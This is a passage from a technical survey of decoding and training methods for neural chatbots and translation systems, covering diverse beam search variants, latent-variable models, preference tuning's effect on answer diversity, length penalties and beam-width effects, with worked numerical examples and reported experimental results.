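The largest chatbot test was less encouraging. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes BlenderBot, an encoder-decoder chatbot from Facebook with up to 9.4 billion parameters. Its developers trained two 2.7-billion-parameter versions that differed only in the loss, let each talk to itself, and asked people which conversation was more engaging. People chose the version trained with unlikelihood loss in 54% of 165 comparisons. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so the result is not evidence of a difference.

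Unlikelihood training reduced stock phrases. In conversations with people, uses of "Do you have" fell from 110 to 60, compared with 6 in the same amount of human conversation, and uses of "lot of fun" fell from 39 to 18, compared with none. But judges found the ordinary version more engaging than Meena in 75% of comparisons, and the unlikelihood version in 64%. They thought the ordinary version sounded more human than Meena in 65% of comparisons, and the unlikelihood version in 70%. The developers think 14-turn conversations are too short for anyone to tire of a phrase. That is plausible, because each judge sees only one or two conversations and the repetition runs across all of them, but the benefit remains unproven.

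### Latent variables

A model can first choose what kind of reply to give, instead of penalising common replies. Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, added a latent variable $z$, a vector of 200 numbers that represents whatever the message leaves open, such as the speaker's hobbies or whether to answer or ask a question back. The chatbot draws $z$ at random from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far, then writes the reply by greedy search, so different draws can lead to different replies to the same message.

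Nobody labels the right $z$ for a training reply, so a second network has to guess it. During training this recognition network sees the message $X$ and the true reply $Y$ and proposes a distribution $q(z \mid X, Y)$. The model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid X, Y)}\bigl[\log P(Y \mid z, X)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid X, Y)\,\|\,p(z \mid X)\bigr) \;\le\; \log P(Y \mid X).$$

The first term rewards values of $z$ from which the decoder can rebuild the reply. The second, a measure of how far two distributions differ, keeps the distribution of those values close to $p(z \mid X)$, from which the chatbot draws $z$ when no reply is available. The whole expression never exceeds the log-probability of the reply, so raising it is an indirect form of maximum likelihood.

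A decoder can predict words well from the preceding words alone, so it learns to ignore $z$. The second term then shrinks to zero, and the model becomes an ordinary encoder-decoder. Zhao and colleagues made $z$ harder to ignore by also training the model to predict, from $z$ and the conversation, which words the reply contains, regardless of order. They also phased in the second term. In a test on news text, the two changes raised that term from 0.05 to 15.9, a sign that $z$ now carried information.

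The evaluation used telephone conversations, with several acceptable replies collected for each message. Precision measures how close the chatbot's replies are to acceptable ones, and recall measures how many of the acceptable ones it comes close to. The baseline was an ordinary model that sampled each word.

| Model | Precision, single words | Recall, single words | Precision, up to four words | Recall, up to four words |
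|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sampling | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.226 | 0.215 |
| Latent variable | 0.372 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.248 |
| Latent variable and dialogue acts | 0.412 | 0.411 | 0.262 | 0.272 |

The plain latent-variable model covered more of the acceptable replies but was less accurate. The third model also learned to predict the reply's dialogue act, such as a statement or a "yes" answer, and improved on both. Its replies could still be odd, such as "okay I am sure about a recycling center" in answer to a question about recycling in Georgia.

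Jiang and de Rijke object that the variety comes from the random draw of $z$, while the underlying model stays the same. In effect, latent variables are another form of sampling, with one random choice for the whole reply instead of one for every word. The advantage is that all the words of a reply can follow from the same choice. But this gives little support to the claim that a well-trained chatbot could do without randomness.

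### Similar answers from preference-tuned models

Current assistants often give similar replies even though they sample, which would be unexpected if maximisation were the cause of blandness. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and compared the answers of many language models. Repeated samples from one model were often close to one another, and models from different developers also gave very similar answers. For instance, when asked for a metaphor about time, most models described it as a river or a weaver.

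Preference tuning likely contributes to the problem. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. A common method maximises the average of the rating $r$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $P_0$. The best solution gives each answer $Y$ to a prompt $X$ a probability proportional to $P_0(Y \mid X)\,e^{r/\beta}$.

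*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. If this adds $\alpha \log P_0(Y \mid X)$ to the rating, then among answers of equal quality

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(Y \mid X) \propto P_0(Y \mid X)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}.$$

The exponent is greater than one, so tuning acts like a lower temperature applied to whole answers. In the earlier example, a stock metaphor has a probability of 0.02 and 400 fresher ones have 0.0015 each, so the stock metaphor makes up 3% of this group. An exponent of 2 raises its share to 31%, and sampling from the tuned model will return it about that often, even without search.

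This is a stronger case against training than most of the older work could make, because it concerns the model's probabilities and not just which output ranks first. However, it faults preference tuning, which deliberately moves the model away from human frequencies, rather than maximum likelihood, which is meant to match them. Overlapping training data, which the formula does not cover, may also make different developers' models similar.

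*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee, and picks one at random. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, but the model has to generate several answers for each one used. Diversity increased more in more capable models. Since changing the request restores much of the variety, preference tuning seems to have suppressed it more than removed it.

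## The view that the beam is too uniform, and methods that force candidates apart

Other researchers blame the search rather than the trained network. They argue that the network can generate good replies, but the beam fills with near-copies of one reply, and the good ones drop out before any reranker can choose them.

Ordinary beam search can return a list of very similar candidates. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* prints five candidates for the film line "Well, why can't you just believe us?", and all five begin "I mean, it's not like we're". They differ in details such as whether the speakers will be together or friends.

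### How one opening takes over the beam

Suppose someone asks a chatbot "What do you have planned tonight?" and the beam width is 2. The network gives "I" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "We" 0.3, so the search keeps both. After "I", it gives "don't" 0.45, "haven't" 0.40 and "might" 0.15. After "We", it gives "might" 0.5, "could" 0.3 and "have" 0.2. That makes six partial replies to compare. (The last two columns belong to the sibling penalty, explained below.)

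| Partial reply | Probability | Log-probability | Rank among siblings | Score with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't | 0.225 | −1.49 | 1 | −1.99 |
| I haven't | 0.200 | −1.61 | 2 | −2.61 |
| We might | 0.150 | −1.90 | 1 | −2.40 |
| We could | 0.090 | −2.41 | 2 | −3.41 |
| I might | 0.075 | −2.59 | 3 | −4.09 |
| We have | 0.060 | −2.81 | 3 | −4.31 |

Ordinary beam search keeps "I don't" and "I haven't". Replies that begin with "We" together have 30% of the probability, but none can now reach the final list, however good its later words would have been. The same can happen at every later word. Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* that when one partial reply is much more probable than the rest, every candidate at the next step often extends it.

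A wider beam delays the loss but may not prevent it, because one opening can have hundreds of continuations that differ by a word or a comma. Kulikov and Miller therefore repeat the whole search several times and exclude partial replies that earlier searches explored. The methods below instead spread out the candidates within a single search.

### Penalising siblings

Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, devised a small change to beam search for translation, and *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* applied it to dialogue. Two candidates are siblings if they extend the same partial reply. The search ranks siblings by probability and scores each candidate as

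$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid X) - \gamma k,$$

where $k$ is the candidate's rank among its siblings and $\gamma$, the diversity rate, sets the size of the penalty. In the example, $\gamma = 0.5$ makes the search keep "I don't" and "We might". "We might" overtakes "I haven't" once $\gamma$ exceeds $\log(0.200/0.150)$, or about 0.29.

With a very large $\gamma$, only the best continuation of each partial reply survives, so the beam becomes several parallel greedy searches from different first words. The penalty also doesn't depend on meaning. "I don't" and "We don't" have different parents, so both could survive and end in "know".

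The method's developers tested it on film subtitles with a beam width of 10. It helped most with long replies. When the human reply had more than 16 tokens, the penalty raised the BLEU score of mutual-information reranking from 1.17 to 1.68. For replies of at most six tokens, the score rose from 2.52 to 2.75. The developers suspect that short replies leave so few possibilities that an ordinary beam is already varied enough. The same probably applies to English-German translation, where the penalty made almost no difference without reranking.

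A fixed $\gamma$ may be too high for some messages and push the search towards improbable text. The developers therefore trained a small network to choose $\gamma$ for each message, using the resulting BLEU score as the reward. In 200 comparisons, judges preferred this version 62% of the time and ordinary beam search 16% of the time. The judges were told to prefer specific replies, as in the original test of mutual information.

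*Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* reports a later comparison, also with mutual-information reranking. Penalising siblings raised distinct-2 from 20.5% to 27.3%, and the share of replies that people thought added information from 43.2% to 54.8%. The share they found coherent rose only from 46.8% to 47.4%. Without the penalty, most of the chosen replies began with "I", because reranking cannot change an opening that all the candidates share.

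The effect on the list itself may be smaller than these results suggest. Ippolito and colleagues found that a related rule, which keeps at most three continuations of each partial reply, hardly changed the variety of ten-reply lists.

### Diverse Beam Search

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, compare the words of the candidates instead of their parents. They divide the beam into groups. At each position, the first group takes an ordinary step of beam search. Every later group does the same, but with a penalty for resembling the groups that have already moved. A candidate in group $g$ scores

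$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid X) + \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{g-1} \Delta(y_1, \dots, y_t;\, Y^h),$$

where $Y^h$ is the set of partial replies in group $h$, $\Delta$ measures how different the candidate is from them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. In the version that worked best, each use of the same word at the same position by an earlier group lowers $\Delta$ by one.

With a beam width of 2, each group in the example holds one reply. The first group starts with "I". In the second group, $\lambda = 0.6$ lowers the score of "I" from −0.69 to −1.29, below the −1.20 of "We", so the reply starts with "We". The next words are "don't" in the first group and "might" in the second. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "I" would still score slightly higher than "We", so both groups would start with "I", and the penalty at the next position would only separate "I don't" from "I haven't".

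This measure compares only words in the same position, so it counts "Well, I don't know" and "I don't know" as completely different. Vijayakumar and colleagues also tried penalising shared phrases wherever they occur and penalising words with similar meanings. Both methods beat ordinary beam search, but neither did better than the simple count.

Their tests covered image captions, questions about images and translation, but not dialogue. On one set of photographs, with a beam width of 20, the number of different four-word sequences per word of output more than doubled. The best caption in each list also improved slightly, from 27.3 to 28.1 on SPICE, a measure of how well a caption's objects and relations match those in human captions. Achieving that score in practice would require a way to pick out the best caption.

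People preferred the new captions to ordinary ones about 60% of the time. The figure was 50% for simple photographs, such as a close-up of one object, and 83% for complex ones. Variety seems to help most when there are many different things to say, as there are in most conversations. When $\lambda$ was too high, the penalty outweighed the model's probabilities and the output became ungrammatical.

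### Random choices and segment-by-segment reranking

Shao and colleagues wanted longer replies, and found two existing methods inadequate. Correcting the score for length made replies longer but less coherent (for example, "I don't own a gun, but I do own a gun"). It also made "I have no idea what you are talking about" more common. Reranking a finished list worked for short replies but not for long ones, because the list contained mostly short replies that varied little.

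Their solution builds the reply in segments of ten tokens. Within a segment, the search keeps two partial replies, as in the example, but chooses them at random:

1. For each partial reply, it draws ten possible next tokens according to their probabilities.
2. From the resulting 20 candidates, it draws two according to their total probability so far.

To keep the example small, suppose the search draws only two tokens for each partial reply, "don't" and "haven't" after "I", and "might" and "could" after "We". If it then draws two different candidates from these four, at least one begins with "We" about 70% of the time. Ordinary beam search would keep neither of the "We" candidates. Shao and colleagues used a beam of two because wider beams behaved more like ordinary beam search.

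At the end of each segment, the system keeps the candidate with the highest value of

$$\frac{P(\text{segment} \mid X, \text{reply so far})}{\sum_{X'} P(\text{segment} \mid X', \text{reply so far})},$$

where $X'$ runs over 15 randomly chosen messages. A segment that would suit any message scores low, much as it would under mutual information. This score was far better than raw probability at recognising real replies. When the model had to pick the true reply from 50 candidates, it succeeded 61% of the time with the new score and 4.7% with raw probability. That supports the view that the standard score is wrong at least as much as it supports the complaint about the beam.

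A third of the new method's replies were longer than 100 characters, compared with almost none from beam search with the length correction. The new method's longer replies were rated at least as highly as its shorter ones, while the baseline's ratings fell sharply with length. When asked about plans for tonight, the baseline replied that it had no idea what it wanted to do with its life, then began to repeat this. The new method replied that it needed to find a place to camp. It could still repeat words, as when it recommended a "sci-fi sci-fi sci-fi novel" to another user.

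Ordinary beam search gave better short replies, so Shao and colleagues used it, without the length correction, whenever its reply was under 40 characters, and used the new method otherwise. On 200 messages, raters preferred this combination in 103 cases and the baseline in 77, and had no preference in 20.

The paper calls this a significant win, but it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. Ordinary beam search produced 133 of the combined system's replies, so some of the gain may come from dropping the length correction. The new method also used a differently trained network. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much the random choices contributed.

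### Maximal marginal relevance

Search engines and summarisation systems had long used maximal marginal relevance to pick items that are relevant but not redundant. Song, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Diversifying Neural Conversation Model with Maximal Marginal Relevance*, apply it at every step of beam search. To fill a beam of width $N$, the search first takes the $2N$ most probable candidates. It then selects $N$ of them one at a time, each time taking the candidate $s$ with the highest value of

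$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(s, X) - (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}(s, S).$$

The first similarity measures how close the candidate's words are in meaning to those of the message. The second measures how many words the candidate shares with the set $S$ of candidates already selected.

In the example, the first four rows of the table go through to the selection. Suppose their similarities to the message are 0.30 for "I don't", 0.25 for "I haven't" and "We might", and 0.20 for "We could". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the search selects "I don't" first. "I haven't" shares one of its two words with "I don't", an overlap of 0.5, so it scores 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125. "We might" shares no words with "I don't" and scores 0.125, so the search selects it second.

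Song and colleagues trained a chatbot on 1.6 million exchanges from a Chinese forum and compared four search methods with a beam width of 30. For 100 messages, three volunteers rated the replies from 0 to 2 and counted the generic ones.

| Search | Generic replies in top ten | Rated quality | distinct-2, top reply | BLEU-1, top reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 56.5% | 0.70 | 0.261 | 0.68 |
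| Sibling penalty | 50.3% | 0.73 | 0.333 | 0.79 |
| Diverse Beam Search | 45.5% | 0.55 | 0.321 | 0.36 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 15.7% | 0.79 | 0.510 | 2.63 |

The volunteers often disagreed about which replies were generic, so the differences between the first three rows are uncertain, but the drop to 15.7% is probably too large for this disagreement to explain. However, maximal marginal relevance changes the score as well as spreading out the beam, because after the first cut it ignores probability and selects partly by relevance to the message. The relevance term might account for much of the gain, but the experiment didn't test it alone. Diverse Beam Search adds only a penalty for similarity, and in this test it made replies more varied but worse.

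*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) scores the whole beam as a set, using the determinant of a matrix that records how similar the candidates are. In a simple case, two candidates with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and similarity $s$ have the determinant $pq(1-s^2)$. This is $0.045(1-s^2)$ for "I don't" and "I haven't", and 0.034 for "I don't" and "We might" if they have nothing in common, so the second pair scores higher once the first pair's similarity exceeds 0.5. The method produced more varied translations than ordinary beam search, with little loss of BLEU. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) still includes the older Diverse Beam Search among its deterministic methods for large language models.

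### Smart Reply

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a feature of Inbox by Gmail, a Google email app with a very large number of users. The feature used an encoder-decoder model and a rule for variety to offer three short replies for the user to tap. A separate network first screened the messages, and about 11% of them got suggestions.

The system's beam search could follow only word sequences that led to an approved reply. To build the set of approved replies, the developers collected a few million common sentences from anonymised email and grouped them by intent, such as thanking someone or declining an invitation. They began with about 100 groups, each with a few hand-picked examples, then used software to add similar sentences and find new groups. Human raters checked the results.

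For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten most probable replies included "Yes, I'll be there", "Yes, I will be there" and "I'll be there!" The system chose three suggestions as follows:

1. It lowered the scores of replies that suit many messages, which pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten.
2. It went down the ranked list and skipped any reply whose intent was already covered.
3. If the top two included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, it ran a second search among negative replies only and put the best one in third place.

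The user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow", in that order. The first two are still similar, so grouping by intent did not remove every near-duplicate.

When the developers switched off the diversity step and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms (a rate of 20% would have dropped to 18.5%). Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from first place, 35% from second and 20% from third. Kannan and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that diversity is crucial, since third place usually held the contrasting reply. The click-through test is better evidence, because it shows what happened without the diversity step. Smart Reply helped with 10% of all replies sent from the mobile app. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version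 that kept a similar diversity step.

Smart Reply also shows that near-copies can come from the network's probabilities, not only from a poor search. With a beam width of 128, the search found the highest-scoring approved reply 99% of the time, and its results were much the same as those from scoring every approved reply. The network gave high probabilities to many versions of "yes", so even a perfect search would have ranked them near the top.

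### When probability still makes the final choice

Smart Reply lets a person choose the reply, but a chatbot has to choose one itself. If it picks the most probable candidate, a more varied list may not change what it sends. For the film line about believing, the sibling penalty produced four new alternatives, including "Because I'm not a good person", but the top reply was still "I mean, it's not like we're going to be together forever", as with ordinary beam search.

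When the chatbot ranks both lists by probability, the varied list can produce a different winner in only two ways. First, it may contain a more probable reply that the ordinary search missed. On one set of images, Vijayakumar and colleagues found more probable captions, with an average log-probability of −6.53 for the best caption, compared with −6.91 for an ordinary beam of the same width. In a chatbot, however, the more probable reply may well be "I don't know". Second, favouring variety may have removed the ordinary winner from the beam, in which case the reply changes because of a search error. Li and colleagues also attributed the greater variety of greedy search to search errors.

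The film experiments in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* let us compare the effect of the candidate list with that of the final choice. They measure diversity with a version of distinct-n that counts words and word pairs together.

| Final choice | Diversity, ordinary list | Diversity, sibling penalty | BLEU, ordinary list | BLEU, sibling penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
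| Most probable reply | 0.032 | 0.049 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Mutual-information reranking | 0.068 | 0.095 | 1.88 | 2.21 |

Changing only the list raised diversity by about half, so the objection does not fully hold. Changing only the final choice more than doubled diversity and raised BLEU by much more. The sibling penalty raised BLEU by 9% when the chatbot sent the most probable reply, and by 18% when it reranked the list.

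## Whether a wider beam makes replies worse, and what length rules change

A wider beam should improve a chatbot's replies if beam search misses good ones because the beam is too narrow or too uniform. But if the score itself favours "I don't know", a wider beam should return that reply more often. Two chatbot experiments seem to have opposite results.

On Twitter conversations, Li and colleagues got less varied replies from a beam of 200 than from greedy search (distinct-2 of 0.107 versus 0.148). BLEU was also lower, at 4.31 versus 4.51. Kulikov and Miller, however, got better results from a beam of 5 than from greedy search. Distinct-2 rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the average human rating on a 1-to-4 scale, corrected for harsh and lenient raters, rose from 2.30 to 2.70.

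Both results could be right, because replies might improve up to a beam width of about 5 and get worse well before 200. Kulikov and Miller chose 5 because smaller beams had worked better than larger ones in their preliminary tests.

The two papers also measured diversity differently. Li and colleagues computed distinct-n over all the test replies, so a chatbot that gives many people the same answer scores lower. Kulikov and Miller computed it within each conversation, which mainly detects a chatbot that repeats itself to one person. A chatbot that asked every new partner about pets could still score well.

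### Kulikov and Miller's experiment

Kulikov and Miller trained one encoder-decoder model on Persona-Chat, a set of about 9,900 conversations between people playing characters described in four or five lines. They used this model with every search method, so differences between methods could not come from training.

Besides greedy and beam search, they tested iterative beam search, which runs 15 searches of width 5. Each search rejects any partial reply that differs in too few word positions from one an earlier search explored. The searches run in parallel to save time. The chatbot takes the best reply from each search and sends the most probable of the 15.

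Crowd workers chatted with a randomly chosen system for at least five or six turns, gave the conversation an overall score, and marked individual exchanges as good or bad. There were about 50 conversations per method. To correct for generous and harsh raters, Kulikov and Miller modelled the score that rater $j$ gives system $i$ as

$$S_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(M_i + B_j,\, 1),$$

where $M_i$ is the quality of the system and $B_j$ is the leniency of the rater. The calibrated scores below are estimates of $M_i$, with their standard deviations. A similar model calibrates the marks for bad exchanges.

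| Measure | Greedy | Beam, width 5 | Iterative beam | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of reply | −9.66 | −7.26 | −5.95 | −42.95 |
| Overall score, raw | 2.56 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.62 |
| Overall score, calibrated | 2.30 ± 0.24 | 2.70 ± 0.27 | 2.67 ± 0.23 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |
| Bad exchanges, raw | 38% | 35% | 31% | 7% |
| Bad exchanges, calibrated | 54% | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| distinct-2, all candidates | | 0.12 | 0.41 | |
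| distinct-2, replies sent | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The evidence that beam search beats greedy search is weaker than the averages suggest. If the errors in the two calibrated scores are independent, beam search's lead of 0.40 is only 1.1 times its standard deviation. The difference in bad exchanges is clearer, but it depends heavily on the calibration, because the raw figures of 38% and 35% differ by only three percentage points.

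Iterative search more than tripled the diversity of the candidates but barely changed the diversity of the replies sent. In one published example, 12 of the 15 candidates from ordinary beam search begin "do you like animals". The candidates from iterative search cover food, colours, hobbies and yoga, and include some nonsense such as "what are your favorite foods? mine is pink." Choosing the most probable candidate then discarded most of this variety.

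Measured by log-probability, better search moved the replies further from human ones. Kulikov and Miller take the low score of human replies (−42.95) as a sign that the model needs improvement. However, the model's perplexity on human replies was 24.84, or an average log-probability of −3.2 per token. A 13-token human reply would therefore score about −42, so the −42.95 adds little information beyond the perplexity.

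### Width or n-gram blocking

Kulikov and Miller's beam searches also used a length penalty and n-gram blocking, but the paper mentions neither for greedy search. A length penalty would have made no difference there, because it changes how candidates are ranked and greedy search has only one. Blocking could have made a large difference. In the published greedy transcript, the chatbot replies "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." This repetition lowers distinct-n and probably annoyed the rater, and blocking repeated three-word sequences would have prevented it.

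A later paper, *EVA2.0* (Gu, Wen and colleagues, 2022), describes a Chinese encoder-decoder chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters. This time, the researchers used n-gram blocking with greedy search from the start, but tested beam search without it before adding other techniques one at a time.

| Decoding | Sensible | Specific | distinct-4, single-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with blocking | 0.80 | 0.70 | 63.1% |
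| Sampling | 0.60 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| Beam search | 0.66 | 0.60 | 43.3% |
| Beam search with sampling | 0.72 | 0.68 | 75.4% |
| The same, with length penalty | 0.70 | 0.66 | 66.2% |
| The same, with blocking | 0.76 | 0.70 | 67.7% |

The method with blocking won both experiments, beam search in Kulikov and Miller's and greedy search in EVA2.0's. When both methods had blocking, their ratings were nearly equal. This suggests that blocking, rather than width, explains much of Kulikov and Miller's gain. The evidence is not conclusive, because the final version of beam search in EVA2.0 also used sampling and a length penalty, and the human ratings covered only 50 conversations per test set.

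### How the score favours short replies

Every added token lowers a reply's total log-probability. If a model has a perplexity of 10 on human text, each extra token makes a typical reply about ten times less probable. A long reply can outscore a shorter one only if its words are easy to predict.

There are three common corrections. One divides the log-probability by the number of tokens $|Y|$, which gives a per-token average. Another adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ for every token. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, use a length penalty that falls between the raw score and the average:

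$$\frac{\log P(Y \mid X)}{lp(Y)}, \qquad lp(Y) = \frac{(5+|Y|)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the score unchanged, and a larger $\alpha$ helps long outputs more. Suppose someone asks a chatbot "What did you do at the weekend?" and the search finds three replies. The token counts include the end marker.

| Reply | Tokens | Raw score | Per-token average | Wu penalty, α = 0.6 | Reward of 0.3 per token |
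|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not much | 3 | −6.0 | −2.00 | −5.05 | −5.1 |
| I went to the beach with my sister | 9 | −7.2 | −0.80 | −4.33 | −4.5 |
| I went to the beach and then I went to the beach again | 14 | −9.8 | −0.70 | −4.91 | −5.6 |

The raw score selects "Not much". The average selects the repetitive reply, because repeated words are easy to predict, which raises the average. The other two rules select the reply about the sister, but only because the settings suit these invented numbers. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value Google normally used for translation, "Not much" would win again, by −5.66 to −6.08.

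In English-French translation, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.8 increased BLEU from 30.3 to 31.2. Wu and colleagues also penalised translations that left source words uncovered. This coverage penalty alone raised BLEU to 31.4, and adding the length correction brought no further gain. A chatbot can't easily use the coverage penalty, because a good reply does not have to cover every word of the message.

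### Wide beams in translation

Researchers have studied beam width more thoroughly in translation than in dialogue, because they can compare translations with human references. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech-English to about 30 for English-Romanian, and widening the beam further nearly always made translations worse. Dividing the score by length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell beyond that. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) also reports a "sweet spot" for beam width, with a well-tuned beam gaining more than one BLEU point over greedy search. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaked at a width of 10 in an English-German test.

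Koehn and Knowles attributed the decline mainly to shorter translations. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) explains how this happens. The probability of the end marker at the first position determines the score of the empty translation. For a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, that score was −10.1, a probability of about 1 in 24,000. The correct translation's score had fallen below that by its third token. But the end marker ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens, so a narrow beam dropped the empty translation immediately. A beam wide enough to keep the empty translation would have returned it.

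They then tested whether correcting the length would remove the problem. Their method learns the reward per token by raising it when outputs are shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they are longer:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \eta\,\bigl(|Y_{\text{human}}| - |Y_{\text{output}}|\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. These are the Russian-English results, with length given relative to the human translations:

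| Beam width | BLEU, raw score | Length, raw score | BLEU, learned reward | BLEU, per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 | 25.3 |

With the raw score, beam search at a width of 1,000 produced empty translations for 37.3% of sentences. Adding a length reward removed nearly all of the decline in quality, but the reward had to be lowered from 0.72 at width 10 to 0.56 at width 1,000. A length rule tuned for one width may therefore make another width look worse than it is.

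Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, independently reached the same diagnosis. With wider beams, the search finds end markers earlier, and the shorter candidates score better. BLEU somewhat exaggerates the damage because it includes its own penalty for short output. Yang et al.'s standard system averaged 87% of the human length, at which the penalty multiplies BLEU by 0.86. But the decline is real, since METEOR, another automatic measure, also fell from 30.9 to 12.8 when Murray and Chiang widened the beam from 10 to 1,000 in their Russian-English test.

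Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict translation length from the source sentence, and penalised candidates shorter than the prediction. With one version of this rule, BLEU rose from 39.4 at beam widths around 15 to 40.0 at widths around 40. The standard system, with a width of 5, scored 36.5. Reply length is harder to predict for a chatbot, because a question such as "How was your day?" can reasonably be answered in two words or two sentences.

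Length may not be the only cause. Ott, Auli and colleagues, in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), found that 2.6% of English-French outputs were copies of the source sentence with greedy search, and 3.5% with a beam width of 20. A narrow beam usually drops a copy because its first word is improbable, but a wider beam can keep it long enough to reach the later words, which are easy to predict. Yang and colleagues object that this kind of copying occurs only in data for European languages, so it cannot explain the decline they found in Chinese-English translation.

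### Empty modes

Even a beam search of width 1,000 is approximate. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the exact mode, the model's most probable translation, for 2,169 English-German sentences. The score of a partial translation can only fall as words are added, so their search could abandon any partial translation that already scored below the best finished one.

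| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation, the mode, was empty for more than half the sentences and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search gave good translations only because it failed to find these modes. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

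Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty output by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source, but many of the results were only slightly longer than that. When they instead made exact search match the length of the beam-search translation, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. With the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9. These tests covered only 48% of the sentences, because exact search with a fixed length was often too slow. On those sentences, exact search did no worse than beam search when its output length was set in either of these ways.

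Stahlberg and Byrne are less optimistic about per-token averages, because both searches that used one scored below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Exact search scored 36.4 and a beam of 10 scored 36.3, so the loss came from the average and not from searching more thoroughly.

Encoder-decoder models do not always give an empty output the highest probability. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as "walked" from "walk". Greedy search often found the most probable output, which was almost never the empty string. An inflection task usually has one short correct answer, so the probability is not divided among many alternatives. Chatbot replies are also often short, but many can be correct, so we can't infer from these results how often a chatbot's most probable reply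 is empty.

A decoder-only model can start looping or stop immediately as the beam widens. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-2 to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns. With a beam width of 32, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With widths of 64 or more, two sizes of GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt. These results come from only one prompt. A wider beam does not always cause more looping, since greedy search looped much more often than a beam of 16 in their larger test.

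### Minimum length in BlenderBot

*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* describes a simpler length rule, used in BlenderBot, that forbids the end marker until the reply reaches a minimum length. Judges read self-chats by versions of the 2.7-billion-parameter model and chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation, with about 140 comparisons for each pair of versions.

| Minimum length in tokens | Preferred to no minimum |
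|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 82% |
| Predicted for each reply: 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 69% |
| Predicted for each reply: 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 81% |

A classifier trained on human conversations set the predicted minimums by estimating how long the next reply should be. This made reply lengths vary more naturally but did no better than a fixed minimum of 20, which the developers adopted.

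With that minimum, the average reply grew from 9.5 to 21.3 tokens, so most replies ended soon after the rule allowed. People talking to each other averaged 18.0. People also wrote more to the chatbot, 16.3 tokens per turn instead of 11.3. Judges preferred the version with the minimum to Meena by 75% to 25%, after splitting evenly between Meena and the version without it. When judges compared the chatbot's conversations with conversations between two people, they chose the chatbot 49% of the time with the minimum, up from 21% without it.

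Without a minimum reply length, a 90-million-parameter version lost 67% to 33% to a system that selected stored human replies. With the minimum, it won 71% to 29%, although this second comparison used conversations with people, while the first used self-chats.

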